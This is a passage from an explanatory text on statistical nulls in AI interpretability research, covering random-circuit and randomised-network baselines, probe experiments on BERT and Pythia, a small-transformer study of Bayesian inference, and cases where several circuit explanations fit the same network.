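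A circuit can also pass because the test lacked the power to find a problem. The induction circuit passed the localisation test with a p-value of 0.67, but the data contained only 40 sequences, and the researchers did not measure how often their tests would miss a real dependence. The preservation test, by contrast, would fail a circuit that was always very slightly worse than the network, because it counts how often the circuit scores lower and ignores by how much.

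Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, which compare each circuit with 100 random ones. They build a random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size. A circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to show that it imitates the network better than at least 90% of random circuits do. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% of the network's connections. The docstring and induction circuits passed against random circuits with 30% of the connections.

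Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the network, this was still true for all but the docstring circuit. But for the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, replacing every signal in the network with one from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's signals. The damage from removing a circuit is therefore, on its own, a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

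These results show that the known circuits are far from arbitrary, though most fall short of the ideal. The tests check where a computation happens, so a circuit could pass all of them while the procedure it carries out remains unknown. In the cue example, the same circuit might either make the network follow the cue on 27% of prompts or add 0.57 to the score of A.

### Randomised networks as a null

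Random circuits come from a network that has learned something. A researcher can apply an analysis to networks with random weights to check whether it would give an impressive result even if the network had learned nothing.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for them, and found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions as a result. The paper gives examples of similar results from networks with random weights, and proposes a test that works like a parametric bootstrap. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network, then checks how often a copy gives a result at least as strong as the original network's.

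The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict some property of a text from a network's activations. In the first experiment, probes used BERT's activations to predict whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes for every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

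In the second, probes predicted whether words were nouns, verbs and so on. Only probes on the middle layers did better than probes on the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and survives a pass through random layers.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, perhaps because parts of place names indicate a region. In the randomised copies, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. If the researchers had compared the probe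 only with guessing, they would have credited the whole network with knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings.

Rejecting this null means the analysis finds more in the trained network than in nearly all of the randomised ones, so training has probably added something. This is directly relevant to the claim that a network has *learned* a procedure. But it doesn't show that the network uses what the analysis found, since a probe can find information that later layers don't use. It also doesn't show whether the network learned a rule or a lookup table, because training can produce either.

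Testing many layers also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. For BERT's 12 layers, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.0042, so a researcher would need at least 239 copies for any layer to pass.

### What each null can reject

Data simulated from a fitted baseline, random circuits and randomised networks all provide null distributions, but each keeps different things fixed:

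| Source of the null distribution | What varies | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Data simulated from a fitted baseline | The answers | The baseline would rarely produce answers like these |
| Random circuits | The choice of connections in one trained network | This circuit does better than most arbitrary ones |
| Randomised networks | The weights | The analysis finds more in this network than in untrained ones |

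A result can be significant under one null and not under another. An untrained network responds differently to different texts, so adding the cue could change its probability of A by an arbitrary amount. With enough prompts, the researcher would reject the single-rate baseline even though the network had learned nothing. The researcher could catch this mistake by comparing the size of the change with that in many randomised networks. A trained network could also differ greatly from every randomised one and still ignore the cue, in which case the single-rate baseline would fit its answers well.

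The researcher should therefore choose the null that matches her claim. If she claims that the answers depend on the cue, she needs the fitted baseline. If she claims that a particular circuit is responsible, she needs random circuits, and if she claims that training put the information there, she needs randomised networks. None of these nulls can show which of two procedures the network uses if both make the same predictions.

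### Tracking a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) combined a test of behaviour with tests of internals in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, on sequences of three symbols. One symbol stands for a parent and two for its children, and each has a value of plus or minus. The parent's value is random, and each child independently matches it with a fixed probability. The three symbols appear in random order.

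There were three families of symbols, in which children matched their parents 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For one family, the network was never trained to predict the parent after seeing both children. If it could do so anyway, it must have applied something it learned from the other two.

Bayes' rule gives the right answers. Each child adds or subtracts a fixed amount of log-odds, which is ln (0.8/0.2), or 1.39, when children match their parents 80% of the time:

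| Children seen | Log-odds that the parent is plus | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One plus | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two pluses | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| One plus, one minus | 0 | 0.50 |

A network that copied the value of the latest child would do well after one child but fail when two children disagreed. The trained networks came much closer to the Bayesian answers than a random baseline, even in the held-out cases, although their KL divergence was about ten times as high there as overall. After two matching children from the held-out family, they were less confident than they should have been.

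Mohammadpour and Franke found that the attention layer inside the networks roughly averages the two children, and that one direction in the resulting activations represents the belief about the parent. This belief has only three levels, for plus, minus and undecided, and a second matching child does not change it. This differs from the networks' behaviour, which suggests that they add up the evidence from each child.

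The extra confidence comes from a later step called layer normalisation, which divides the activations by their size. The activations are smaller after two children than after one, so the division amplifies the belief. In the held-out family, the activations shrank only 67% as much as in the others, which explains why the networks were underconfident. The network takes an average and then rescales it, although a model that adds evidence would have fitted the answers fairly well.

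The researchers then changed the belief directly by adding to the activations along that direction. If the network uses this direction as a belief about the parent, its prediction for the unseen child should also change. With a match rate of 80%, raising the probability that the parent is plus to 0.94 should raise the probability that the unseen child is plus to 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76. The two predictions moved together roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and the agreement was closest when children matched their parents 90% of the time.

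This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit alone, because the intervention could have changed one prediction without the other. The match is still approximate. In the paper's simplified formula, both log-odds rise in proportion to the added belief. At a match rate of 80%, adding three units to a neutral belief would raise the predicted probability for the unseen child to about 0.91, while under Bayes' rule it would be 0.79 and cannot exceed 0.80.

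Mohammadpour and Franke call the mechanism "genuine Bayesian inference for the task", which is reasonable if we judge it by what it computes and accept some error. But for each network they kept the version whose predictions were closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data, so the study doesn't show how often training leads to this behaviour. They also say their results do not transfer directly to large language models.

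Even these networks could not learn whether the data came from a common cause or from a chain in which one child influences the parent and the parent influences the other child. Both processes can produce exactly the same sequences, so no network could distinguish them by training on the sequences alone.

### When several internal explanations fit

Tests on a network's internals can also leave more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input of 0 or 1, and two internal components, A and B, each copy it. The network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, because A and B are interchangeable.

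None of these circuits has all three properties that Shi and colleagues look for. The circuit with only A fails localisation because B can still do the task without A. The circuit with both components fails minimality because it works just as well with one of them removed. When a network has a backup, a circuit can therefore fail these tests even if the researcher understands the network completely.

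Interventions can resolve this case. If the researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. This works because the researcher already knows where the two pathways are. In a large network, where pathways may be active only on some inputs, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

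*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched systematically for multiple valid explanations of the same network's behaviour. It found that several circuits could replicate the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the same causal tests on one network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), these experiments used small networks trained on logical functions, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. The 2026 paper's own results suggest that the problem persists in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

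One could reply that a network must still run some particular computation, even if current tests can't identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this may be true, but points out that identifying the computation requires evidence that rules out the others. Until researchers have that evidence, it recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For the two-component network before any intervention, they would report that either component is enough to produce the output, and that the evidence does not show whether the network relies on A, B or both.
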